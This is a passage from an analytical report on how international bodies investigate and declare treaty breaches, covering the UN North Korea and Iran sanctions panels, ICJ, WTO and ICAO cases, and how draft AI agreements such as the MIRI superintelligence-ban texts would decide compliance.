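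The UN describes the panel's mandate as to "gather, examine and analyze" information on how states applied the sanctions, particularly on "incidents of non-compliance". The panel therefore took the first two of the four steps towards declaring a breach and left the rest to the committee and the Council. It could also report violations by countries other than North Korea, such as buying North Korean weapons.

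Much of the evidence came from governments. Resolution 1874 required any state that inspected or seized suspicious cargo to report the details to the committee. The panel could ask for more information and, if a government invited it, visit the country and examine the seized goods. The Council urged all states to cooperate, but the panel could not compel them. In its first report, the UN Panel of Experts (2010) analysed four cases of banned arms exports and described how North Korea had disguised them. The experts said the views in the report were theirs alone, so they could accuse a state without committing any government to the accusation.

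The OPCW's investigators announced their standard of proof before they named anyone, but practice among sanctions panels seems to have been less settled. In the *Compendium* of a High Level Review of UN sanctions, representatives of expert groups called for clear, public methods, including standards of evidence. They thought this would make governments more willing to share information.

The panel wrote a midterm and a final report each year. The committee discussed each report before it went to the Council, and although the committee did not have to approve the text, its members could question findings and press for changes. They also had influence earlier on, because the panel worked under the committee's direction and sent it a programme of work, and the Secretary-General consulted the committee before appointing the panel's experts. After a report came out, each member had still more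 power, because the committee decided by consensus and one objection could stop it from acting on a recommendation or adding a smuggler to its sanctions list.

### The Russian veto of March 2024

The United States, which drafts the Council's resolutions on North Korea, circulated a text in February 2024 to extend the panel's mandate for another year. China and Russia demanded changes, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), a briefing from a research organisation that follows the Council. China wanted to drop the midterm report and to require the committee's endorsement before any report went to the Council. Since the committee works by consensus, any one of its 15 members could then have blocked a report. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire every year unless the Council renewed them.

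The panel's experts also disagreed about whether they had the authority to report on individual missile launches, so South Korea proposed wording to confirm that they did. After China and Russia objected, the Americans weakened this to a request that the panel keep the committee "informed" of North Korean breaches. They also agreed to make the midterm report confidential and to add that the Council was prepared to review whether the sanctions were still appropriate. They did not accept China's proposed endorsement rule or Russia's proposed yearly expiry.

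On 28 March 2024, 13 Council members voted to renew the panel's mandate, Russia voted against and China abstained. Russia's vote defeated the resolution because Russia is a permanent member with a veto. According to the UN's summary of the debate, the American representative pointed out that the Council had renewed the mandate unanimously for 14 years.

Russia's representative argued that the sanctions were "detached from reality", had not encouraged dialogue and placed a heavy burden on North Korea's people. He also said that the panel printed biased information, analysed newspaper headlines and assessed poor-quality photographs, and that it "is now a weapon". China supported a yearly review of the sanctions, and its representative said they had increased tensions and worsened the humanitarian situation.

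The American representative said Russia had another motive for its veto, since the panel had begun over the previous year to report on Russia's own violations. Several governments linked the veto to Russia's alleged purchases of North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught red-handed. Russia replied that Western governments wanted to use the panel to spread "unfounded insinuations".

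Russia's complaints do not explain why the investigation had to end. Poor photographs justify demanding better evidence, and civilian hardship justifies easing the sanctions, which stayed in force after the veto. The timing supports the American explanation, but Russia was probably also using the renewal as leverage. It had offered to extend the panel on its own terms, and NK News' *Russia calls sanctions panel an 'obedient tool' of North Korea's foes* reports that Russia's foreign ministry blamed the West for rejecting its proposals. Talks to save the panel failed, and it disbanded on 30 April 2024.

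### A mandate that lapses unless renewed

The sanctions stayed in force after the panel ended because they had no expiry date. To lift them, Russia would have needed a new resolution, with nine votes in favour and no veto from another permanent member. But the panel needed a new resolution every year to continue, so Russia could end it by voting no. Russia did not have to win over any other government or show that a report was wrong, and it did not have to abstain even though the panel was reporting on Russia's conduct. It had used its veto in the same way in 2017 to end the joint UN-OPCW investigation in Syria.

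If the panel's mandate had been open-ended, closing it would have required a Council resolution, which any permanent member could have vetoed. Russia's proposal that the sanctions expire each year would have let a single permanent member end them too, by vetoing their renewal.

Fixed terms give governments a regular chance to change an investigator's tasks or drop an investigator that does poor work. A government may also agree to an investigation more readily if it knows that the mandate will end. Drafters could keep the yearly review but let the mandate continue unless the Council votes to end it. But one permanent member could then veto ending a bad panel.

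The committee still exists, and it amended an entry on its sanctions list on 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). But it has no experts to investigate for it. In June 2026 a human rights group in Seoul reported that North Korea's banned coal exports had rebounded in the absence of UN oversight, using a shipping network that runs through China and Russia (AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026)). The loss of the panel may have contributed, but the trade also depends on whether China and Russia enforce the sanctions, and the panel could never force them to.

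### Eleven governments take over

In October 2024, eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to report on violations of the North Korea sanctions. They are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. They run the Team themselves, outside the UN.

The Team published its first report in May 2025. According to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*, the report found that North Korea had sent Russia weapons and troops, that Russia had sent fuel and weapons in return, and that both had broken UN rules. In the American account, the panel had lost its mandate over this same subject.

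The second report, in October 2025, covered North Korea's hacking and its IT workers abroad. The Team found that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion between January and September, including $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit (Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*). 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber activities. The United States later put the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion.

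In September 2026 the Team reported on North Korean workers abroad, whom other countries should have sent home by 2019. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most were in China. Between 15,000 and 30,000 were in Russia, where some built military drones. Russia gave workers student visas to disguise them as students. The highest estimate of the total is almost three times the lowest, probably because nobody could count the workers at their workplaces in China and Russia.

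The Team differs from the panel it replaced in most of the ways that matter for a fact-finding body:

| | UN panel | Monitoring Team |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Security Council resolution | Agreement among eleven governments |
| Who investigates | Experts whom the Secretary-General appoints | The participating governments |
| Main evidence | Information from states, UN bodies and others; visits by invitation | The governments' own information and open sources |
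| Who receives the reports | The committee, then the Council | The public, through the Team's website |
| What ends it | The Council fails to renew it | Its members stop taking part |

The Team may well have better intelligence than the panel had, because it draws directly on what its members know. But the Council called on all states to cooperate with the panel, and the Team cannot rely on that call. Before its 2026 report, the Team notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond. It printed the replies that it judged to contain new, substantive information.

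The Team's lack of neutrality is a bigger problem. The United States and its partners collect the evidence, decide what it shows and then impose their own sanctions. In October 2026, eleven countries and the European Union issued a statement that highlighted the Team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The findings may still be true, but readers outside the group have no confirmation from a neutral investigator.

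North Korea has called the Team a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*). It has also called the Team's work illegal and unconnected to the UN. The charge of illegality is weak, since governments are generally free to investigate whether others obey the rules and to publish what they find. But the Team does lack UN status, which affects how other governments receive its reports. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members seem to feel the Team has less authority than a body with a Council mandate. The forecast suggests admitting more countries and explaining more about how the Team operates.

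Russia's complaint that the UN panel served the West would apply with more force to the Team. The Team's members answer that the veto left no effective international way to monitor the sanctions, and that they are helping to implement resolutions the Council itself adopted. This is a good reason to have the Team, but it does not make the Team neutral. Russia also lost influence through its veto, because it sits on no committee that discusses the Team's reports and cannot vote to end the Team's work.

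### The dispute over Iran's panel

In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the 2015 nuclear deal and triggered "snapback", a procedure for restoring the UN sanctions that the deal had suspended. The sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council adopts a resolution to keep them suspended. A permanent member can therefore restore sanctions by vetoing that resolution, whereas Russia used its veto to end the monitoring of North Korea. No veto was needed against Iran, because a resolution to extend the sanctions relief won only four votes on 26 September, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the UN.

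Most Council members say the sanctions returned the next day, along with the sanctions committee and its panel of experts. China and Russia say that the three European governments had no right to trigger snapback, and that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when the resolution endorsing the nuclear deal was due to expire. The Europeans answer that snapback was valid and that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have expired (Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026)). France adds that the UN Secretary-General has acknowledged the return of the resolution that created the panel.

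The UN's political affairs chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, proposed eight experts for the panel, but the committee did not approve them, apparently because China and Russia objected. The two governments also blocked the committee's draft reports to the Council. They maintain that the committee no longer exists, but it decides by consensus, so their objections still took effect. The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on chairs for other committees in 2026. In August the North Korea committee still had no chair.

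Opponents of the committee could not stop the Council from discussing it, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In March and again in June 2026, the Council voted 11 to 2, with two abstentions, to go ahead with a meeting on the committee's work. But it could not appoint the experts or renew their mandate by procedural vote.

On 17 September 2026, eight days after the IAEA Board voted to refer Iran to the Council, Russia and China ended the Iran sanctions panel by vetoing an American resolution to extend its mandate. Eleven Council members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The panel had had no members in the year since snapback because appointing them required consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

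Russia said the resolution had no legal basis because snapback was illegal. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, accused the two governments of trying "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities". She said that expert appointments for Yemen and the Central African Republic had also been delayed or refused. If so, a permanent member can weaken a panel before its mandate expires by keeping it short of experts.

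The Iran committee has no expiry date, so the governments that recognise it consider that it continues without the panel. The United States now plans to focus on appointing a chair and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentions another possible step, a monitoring team on the North Korean model that would include France, Germany, Britain and the United States. This team's neutrality would be even harder to defend, since the United States has bombed Iran.

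## Courts and tribunals judging compliance on technical evidence

Governments disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran are back in force, but they have not taken the question to court. An international court can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The main international court is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect its 15 judges to nine-year terms.

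### Consent, and what a judgment adds

Two governments can agree to take an existing dispute to the Court. A treaty can contain a clause that sends disputes about it to the Court. A state can also accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance, usually with exceptions, over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same.

The Court cannot hear a case without such consent. In September 2025 Mali accused Algeria of destroying a Malian military drone over Malian territory. *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (Centre for International Law, 2025) explains that the Court will take no step unless Algeria agrees to be sued. In 2014 the Marshall Islands accused all nine nuclear-armed states of failing to pursue disarmament, but only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because only those three had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The Court dismissed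 them in 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The judges split 8 to 8 in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

When the Court has jurisdiction, it offers several things that a council of governments rarely does. Each side sees the other's evidence and can answer it. The judges must give reasons, and those who disagree can publish their own opinions. The judgment binds both parties and cannot be appealed. A state cannot block a judgment by refusing to take part, although the Court must then satisfy itself that the claim is well founded. If the losing state does not comply, the winner can turn to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

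### Three cases that turned on experts

The Court's judges are lawyers, and for most of its history they rarely sought outside scientific help. Three cases show how their practice changed.

| Case | Technical question | Who chose the experts | Main votes | From filing to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulp Mills (Argentina v. Uruguay), 2010 | Did a mill pollute a shared river? | The parties | 13–1 that Uruguay failed to notify; 11–3 that it did not break its duties on pollution | 4 years |
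| Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan), 2014 | Was Japan's whaling "for purposes of scientific research"? | The parties | 12–4 that it was not | 3 years 10 months |
| Armed Activities, reparations (Congo v. Uganda), 2022 | How much damage did Uganda cause? | The Court | 12–2 for the largest award | 22 years 7 months |

**Pulp Mills.** In a 1975 treaty, Argentina and Uruguay agreed to inform each other of projects that could affect the river on their border. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills without following the treaty's procedure. The Court could establish that breach from the official correspondence. The pollution claim was harder to judge, because the duty was one of due diligence and the two governments submitted rival scientific studies. The Court weighed the studies itself and found that Argentina had not proved its case. McDermott, writing in a Boston College law review, points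 out that Argentina won on notification but got no remedy. The Court considered its declaration of the breach sufficient.

Some of the scientists had addressed the Court as members of the parties' legal teams, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The Court said such scientists should testify as experts in future, but it did not appoint any experts of its own.

Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma voted against the finding on pollution, but their *Joint dissenting opinion* (2010) does not conclude that Uruguay had polluted the river. They thought the Court's method left them unable to tell. They wrote that judges could not decide unaided whether a two-dimensional or a three-dimensional model was the right way to represent the river's flow. In their view, the Court had avoided this problem by putting the burden on Argentina to prove claims that the judges could not fully understand.

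The two dissenting judges pointed to powers the Court already had. Under Article 62 of its rules, it could have asked the parties to bring experts to be questioned by both sides and the bench. Under Article 50 of its Statute, it could have commissioned its own experts and let the parties comment on their report. It had done this in the Corfu Channel case of the 1940s, when three naval experts assessed whether Albania could have seen ships laying mines off its coast. An arbitral tribunal in a dispute between Guyana and Suriname had also appointed its own expert, a hydrographer. The judges also objected to what they called *experts fantômes*, specialists the Court consults in private and whose advice the parties never see.

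*Declaration of Judge Yusuf* added that an expert report ordered by the Court would have given both governments more confidence in the technical assessment. These criticisms do not show that the Court reached the wrong result. An accuser can reasonably lose because its evidence is too weak, but the judges must be able to tell whether it is. The Court seems to have accepted the point. A speech published by the ICJ (2018) gave the parties' habit of using scientists as counsel as one reason the Court might need its own experts.

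**Whaling in the Antarctic.** The 1946 whaling convention lets a government permit the killing of whales for scientific research. Japan relied on this exemption for a programme in the Southern Ocean, which Australia argued was commercial whaling in disguise. Australia called two scientists and Japan called one. This time the scientists appeared as experts, and opposing counsel cross-examined them before the judges questioned them. Japan's expert, Lars Walløe, conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they set their sample sizes.

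The Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It did not try to decide whether the research was good science or what Japanese officials privately intended. Japan had said it needed about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. In the first seven seasons its ships killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and in one later season they took only 103 minkes, yet Japan maintained that the research was on course. Japan had also given little thought to non-lethal methods, and the programme had by then produced only two peer-reviewed papers. The Court concluded that the killing was not for research and ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

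Judge Owada, one of the four dissenters, objected that the convention contains no such test of reasonableness and leaves the decision on permits to the government concerned. The convention does give governments that decision, but an exemption that each state could define for itself would put no limit on whaling. The Court's test is useful because judges can compare a state's conduct with its own account of what it is doing, without settling a scientific controversy or proving bad faith.

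Japan complied with the judgment by ending the programme, but it remained free to prevent similar cases. In 2015 it excluded disputes over living marine resources from its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and then began a new research hunt. It left the convention in 2019.

In its 2005 *Armed Activities* judgment, the Court held that Uganda had unlawfully used force in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and was responsible for looting and killings there. The two governments could not agree on compensation, so the case returned to the Court, where Congo claimed more than $11 billion. In 2020 the Court used Article 50 to appoint four experts on deaths, property and natural resources. Uganda objected that this relieved Congo of its duty to prove its own claim. Both governments commented on the experts' report and questioned the experts at a hearing.

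Even with the experts' help, the Court had to use its own judgment. One expert estimated that the conflict had caused nearly five million excess deaths, including deaths from disease and hunger, whereas another counted fewer than 15,000 civilians killed directly. The Court set the first figure aside and decided that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths. It awarded $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. It accepted most of the expert's method on natural resources but showed no calculation for the $225 million. Readers can therefore check the experts' work more easily than they can check how the Court used it to reach the award.

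### Trade rulings that stand unless everyone objects

The World Trade Organization (WTO) keeps governments formally in charge but makes it almost impossible for them to block a ruling. A panel, normally of three independent people, hears a complaint and writes a report. Panels can consult scientists, and did so in a dispute over hormones in beef, one of the examples that Al-Khasawneh and Simma recommended to the ICJ. The report then goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, where all WTO members sit.

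Under the trade system that preceded the WTO, members adopted dispute reports by consensus, so the losing state could block a ruling against itself. Since 1995 they have used reverse consensus, which means a report stands unless every member agrees to reject it. Rejection is practically impossible because the winner would have to agree. The same rule applies when the winner asks for permission to retaliate against a state that ignores a ruling.

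Appeals are an exception, because WTO governments cannot adopt a report until any appeal has finished. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case. Governments appoint those members by ordinary consensus, so any one government can block an appointment. The United States complained that the body exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines, and refused to agree to new appointments. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear new appeals. A losing government can now stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after the European Union won a panel ruling against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore.

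The WTO's founders protected its rulings from a veto but not the appointments to its appeals body. China and Russia used the same weakness to keep the Iran sanctions panel without experts. In 2020 the European Union, China and other WTO members agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead, but this helps only against governments that have joined the agreement.

### A council that sits as a court: flight MH17

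In the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), governments judge disputes, and the losing state can appeal to the ICJ. Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the ICAO Council decides disputes that members cannot settle by negotiation. A Council member may not vote on a dispute to which it is a party. Decisions require a majority of all Council members, which was 19 when the Council had 36 seats. An amendment in force since June 2026 raised the number of seats to 40, according to ATCNews' *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly* (2026), so a majority is now 21.

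On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). They relied on Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia disputed the Council's jurisdiction, but the Council upheld it, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings*. Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024, and the Council continued without it.

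On 12 May 2025, after written submissions and oral hearings, the Council voted that Russia had broken Article 3 bis. According to ICAO, this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. The governments on the Council adopted the full decision, with its reasons, on 30 June, seven weeks after they voted. A court, by contrast, normally settles its reasoning before it announces a result.

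Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. It relies mainly on Article 89 of the convention, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in war, to argue that the convention did not apply to the fighting in eastern Ukraine and that the Council had no power to decide the case. It also disputes the standard of proof, the procedure, the remedies and the attribution of the attack to Russia. In a statement quoted in Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia's 'deplorable' MH17 appeal*, Russia complained that the Dutch-led investigation relied mostly on facts from Ukraine, and that both countries were interested parties.

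The Council had answered the argument about war by holding that Article 3 bis does not prohibit lawful self-defence or operations that comply with the laws of war (quoted in Pezzano, 2026, *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*). On that reading, a state at war still has to show that its attack was lawful. Pezzano goes further and argues that an aggressor can never rely on Article 89. He concedes that this would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

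The parties also disagree about how much of the case the ICJ should reopen. Australia and the Netherlands emphasise that an appeal is a limited review and that the Council has already compiled an extensive record. Russia says the case raises new legal questions and complex facts. The convention does not settle the point. Re-examining all the evidence would reduce the Council's work to little more than a first hearing. If the judges defer to the Council, no court will have examined the facts in this case, although Russia gave up the chance to contest them fully when it walked out.

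The Court set deadlines of 29 June 2026 for Russia's written case and 29 January 2027 for the reply, with hearings to follow. In November 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said that it had nine grounds of appeal and that the Council's decision was frozen, according to the news agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). Under Article 86 of the convention, an appeal does suspend such a decision until the Court rules.

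Iran has a similar appeal before the Court, filed in April 2025 against a Council decision of the month before, according to the ICJ's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025). The Council case concerns the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in January 2020. Four Arab states had already challenged the fairness of the Council's procedure in 2018, when they appealed against Council decisions in favour of Qatar. In its judgments of July 2020 the Court found no fundamental unfairness, but said it could review the Council's decisions better if they contained reasons.

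### How arms control treaties keep judges out

The nuclear safeguards system has an arbitration clause, but it excludes the most important disputes. Under paragraph 22 of the IAEA's standard agreement, either the state or the agency can take other disputes about the agreement to a three-member tribunal. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose the chair. If one side refuses to name anyone, the president of the ICJ can make the appointment, so neither side can prevent the tribunal from forming. Decisions require two votes and are binding.

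The arbitration clause excludes disputes about "a finding by the Board under paragraph 19" or about any action the Board takes because of such a finding. Paragraph 19 applies when the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. A state can therefore arbitrate over an inspector's access to a building, but not over the conclusion that inspectors could not rule out diversion.

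The wording does not mention findings of non-compliance under Article XII.C of the agency's statute. If the Board relied on that article alone, a state might try to arbitrate whether it had broken its agreement. The agency could reply that the power to make such findings comes from the statute, which the tribunal has no authority to interpret. The Board avoided the question in Iran's case by invoking both provisions.

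The statute itself lets disputes over its meaning go to the ICJ. But only states can be parties before the Court, so an accused government would have to sue another member rather than the agency. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows disputes to go to the Court only by mutual consent, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause on the Court.

### Would a court do better than a council?

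The obvious objection to courts is that they are slow. Uruguay's mill began operating in November 2007, more than two years before the judgment, after the Court had refused to halt construction. A state secretly enriching uranium could do a great deal in the four years such a case can take, and if it had access to arbitration, it could argue that the IAEA Board should wait for the outcome. But councils can be slow too. The Board took fifteen months to refer Iran after finding it in breach. The ICJ can also issue binding interim orders quickly. In March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine sued, it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations there. Russia ignored the order, so speed was not the main problem in that case.

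Secret evidence is harder to use in court than in a political body. Intelligence agencies may brief friendly governments before a council vote, but a judge who relies on a document normally has to let the accused state see it. An accuser may therefore lose a case in which it is right because its best evidence is secret. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to hand over naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the International Court of Justice did not hold the refusal against it. The disclosure rule also protects an innocent state from a charge it cannot examine, and it makes the court's findings more convincing to outsiders.

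Powerful states also tend to refuse jurisdiction. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain now has a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Fitzmaurice adds that litigation between two parties suits environmental treaties poorly, because their obligations are owed to all members. Neither objection rules out a jurisdiction clause that every state accepts when it joins a treaty. Russia could not veto the MH17 case, because the Chicago Convention gives the ICAO Council jurisdiction over all its members, and Russia wanted to remain in the aviation system. It later appealed, while insisting, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia appeals UN court ruling over MH17*, that this did not mean it recognised the Council's decision. However, some governments may refuse to join a treaty with such a clause, or may leave it, as Japan left the whaling convention.

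The best argument for a court is that it protects against a biased council. Iran had no such protection when the United States, after bombing its nuclear sites, voted to report it to the Security Council. Judges have national loyalties too. In Pulp Mills, the judge Uruguay appointed for the case cast the only vote against the finding on notification, and Argentina's appointee dissented on pollution. Japan's judge dissented in the whaling case. But each had only one vote among 14 or more, had to give reasons and could not take instructions from a government.

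A second body's agreement can also strengthen a sound finding. In 2025, the European Court of Human Rights separately found Russia responsible for the destruction of MH17, as Government.nl's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026) notes. The court's ruling makes it harder to dismiss the ICAO decision as the work of hostile governments, though both bodies drew on much of the same investigation.

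At ICAO, an appeal to judges suspends the council's decision, but the drafters of an AI agreement could leave a finding in force during an appeal. They could also set a deadline of a few months and limit the judges to deciding whether the council followed its procedure, understood the obligation and had evidence that could support its conclusion. The accused state would get a hearing before people who do not answer to its rivals, and it could not use the appeal to delay the consequences. However, a wrongly accused state could suffer sanctions before the judges cleared it.

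## Breach-finding bodies in draft AI agreements

No AI treaty in force has inspectors to check limits on AI development, or a council or court that can decide a state has broken them. The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Albania became the convention's 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed only one, from the European Union.

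Even in force, the convention would set no limit on how powerful an AI system may be. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and parties may exempt work that protects their national security. Its Conference of the Parties can identify problems, recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, and help parties reach a "friendly settlement" of disputes, but declaring a breach is not among its tasks. Parties also report to the Conference and set up domestic oversight bodies.

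### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
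- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The expert checks come closest to fact-finding, but they would apply to developers, and the proposal names no body to judge whether a government has failed to make its developers accept them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, plans to publish standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute could supply skills that many governments lack, but because it answers to one government, it could hardly serve as a neutral secretariat.

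Compliance with a promise to keep AI under control would also be hard to judge. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Without an agreed test of control, governments could argue indefinitely over whether one of them had broken the promise.

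A new inspectorate looks unlikely for now. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that all G20 members backed an American-led approach in September 2026 that favours existing regulators over new ones for AI.

### Two drafts that would ban superintelligence

The most detailed proposals come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. They believe that building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made that case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, admits that its writers are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

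In November 2025, four MIRI researchers published a second draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps most of the first draft's obligations but changes who decides whether a party has breached them. The researchers accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

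Both texts measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. They ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require governments to report runs above 10²² in advance. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the upper limit. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. A council could establish some breaches by comparing a figure with a limit, as with the Montreal Protocol's limits on refrigerants. Others would take more judgment, because both texts also restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer.

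| | Book draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | United States and China; others may join later |
| Meeting of all parties | At least once a year, with one vote each | Review conference every three years |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Declaring a breach | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
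| Approving training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency | American and Chinese inspectors, who both have to agree |
| Amending the main text | Any party can block | Consensus of the council |

### A council of fifteen

Suppose a satellite image suggests an undeclared data centre. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, any party could raise the matter with the government concerned, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. A party not satisfied with the explanation could ask the Executive Council of a new International Superintelligence Agency for a challenge inspection. The Council could also act on an analysis by the agency's staff. If a majority of the Council approved the inspection, the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving it.

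The Council has the same make-up as the UN Security Council, but no member has a veto. Two-thirds of its members must attend, and a majority then "determines" whether a state broke the treaty. The draft does not specify whether this means a majority of all members or of those voting, though it does for changes to technical rules. If it finds a breach, the Council can order extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes. The conference of all parties considers the compliance matters that the Council reports, but has no stated power to overturn a finding.

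This arrangement would let other governments outvote the United States, China or Russia. That would be a big change from the Security Council, where Russia ended the North Korea panel with a single vote. All three governments would probably resist it.

Scher and colleagues modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the resulting rule is weaker. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it, whereas both AI texts require the council to approve it first. They also let the inspected government approve the inspectors. Standing lists of approved names should limit delays, but a government could keep its list short by rejecting candidates. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council raises the limit.

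The book draft attaches one serious consequence to a lack of evidence. If the agency concludes that its methods cannot give enough assurance about how AI chips are being used, the operator must switch them off, and the agency verifies that they stay off. The IAEA Board can also act when inspectors cannot rule out diversion, but its member governments have to vote first. Under the book draft, a state that hindered monitoring would lose the use of its chips until it cooperated, even if no one had proved that it cheated.

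Under another clause, if the agency "determines" that a declared training run violates the treaty, it gives all parties enough information to determine whether a violation occurred. The agency, its Council and each government could therefore reach different conclusions, and the draft does not specify whose would prevail.

### A council of two

In the November agreement, the United States and China are the only council members at first. They have to agree on every "proactive" decision, a term the text does not define but which presumably includes declaring a breach. Either can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which replaces the book draft's secretariat. The agreement drops the annual conference of all parties. The technical body passes everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments, which also run their own verification. The same two governments would thus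 help collect the facts, assess them, declare a breach and choose the response.

Scher and colleagues defend this design by arguing that the United States and China lead in AI and do not trust each other, so each will want to check compliance for itself. They also argue that other powerful states will join only if the terms suit their interests, and that a small council can change the rules quickly as AI advances. The technical body's Director-General can tighten the FLOP limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

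These are good reasons to give the two countries a large role, but they do not solve the problem of judging either of them. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board decides by majority. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission is a closer match, since its two delegations also had to agree. They never settled the dispute over Russia's missile. The technical body would improve on that treaty, because both governments would see the same declarations and inspection results. But if inspectors found an illegal training run in the United States, the American government could still block a finding of breach, and it could have blocked a challenge inspection before that.

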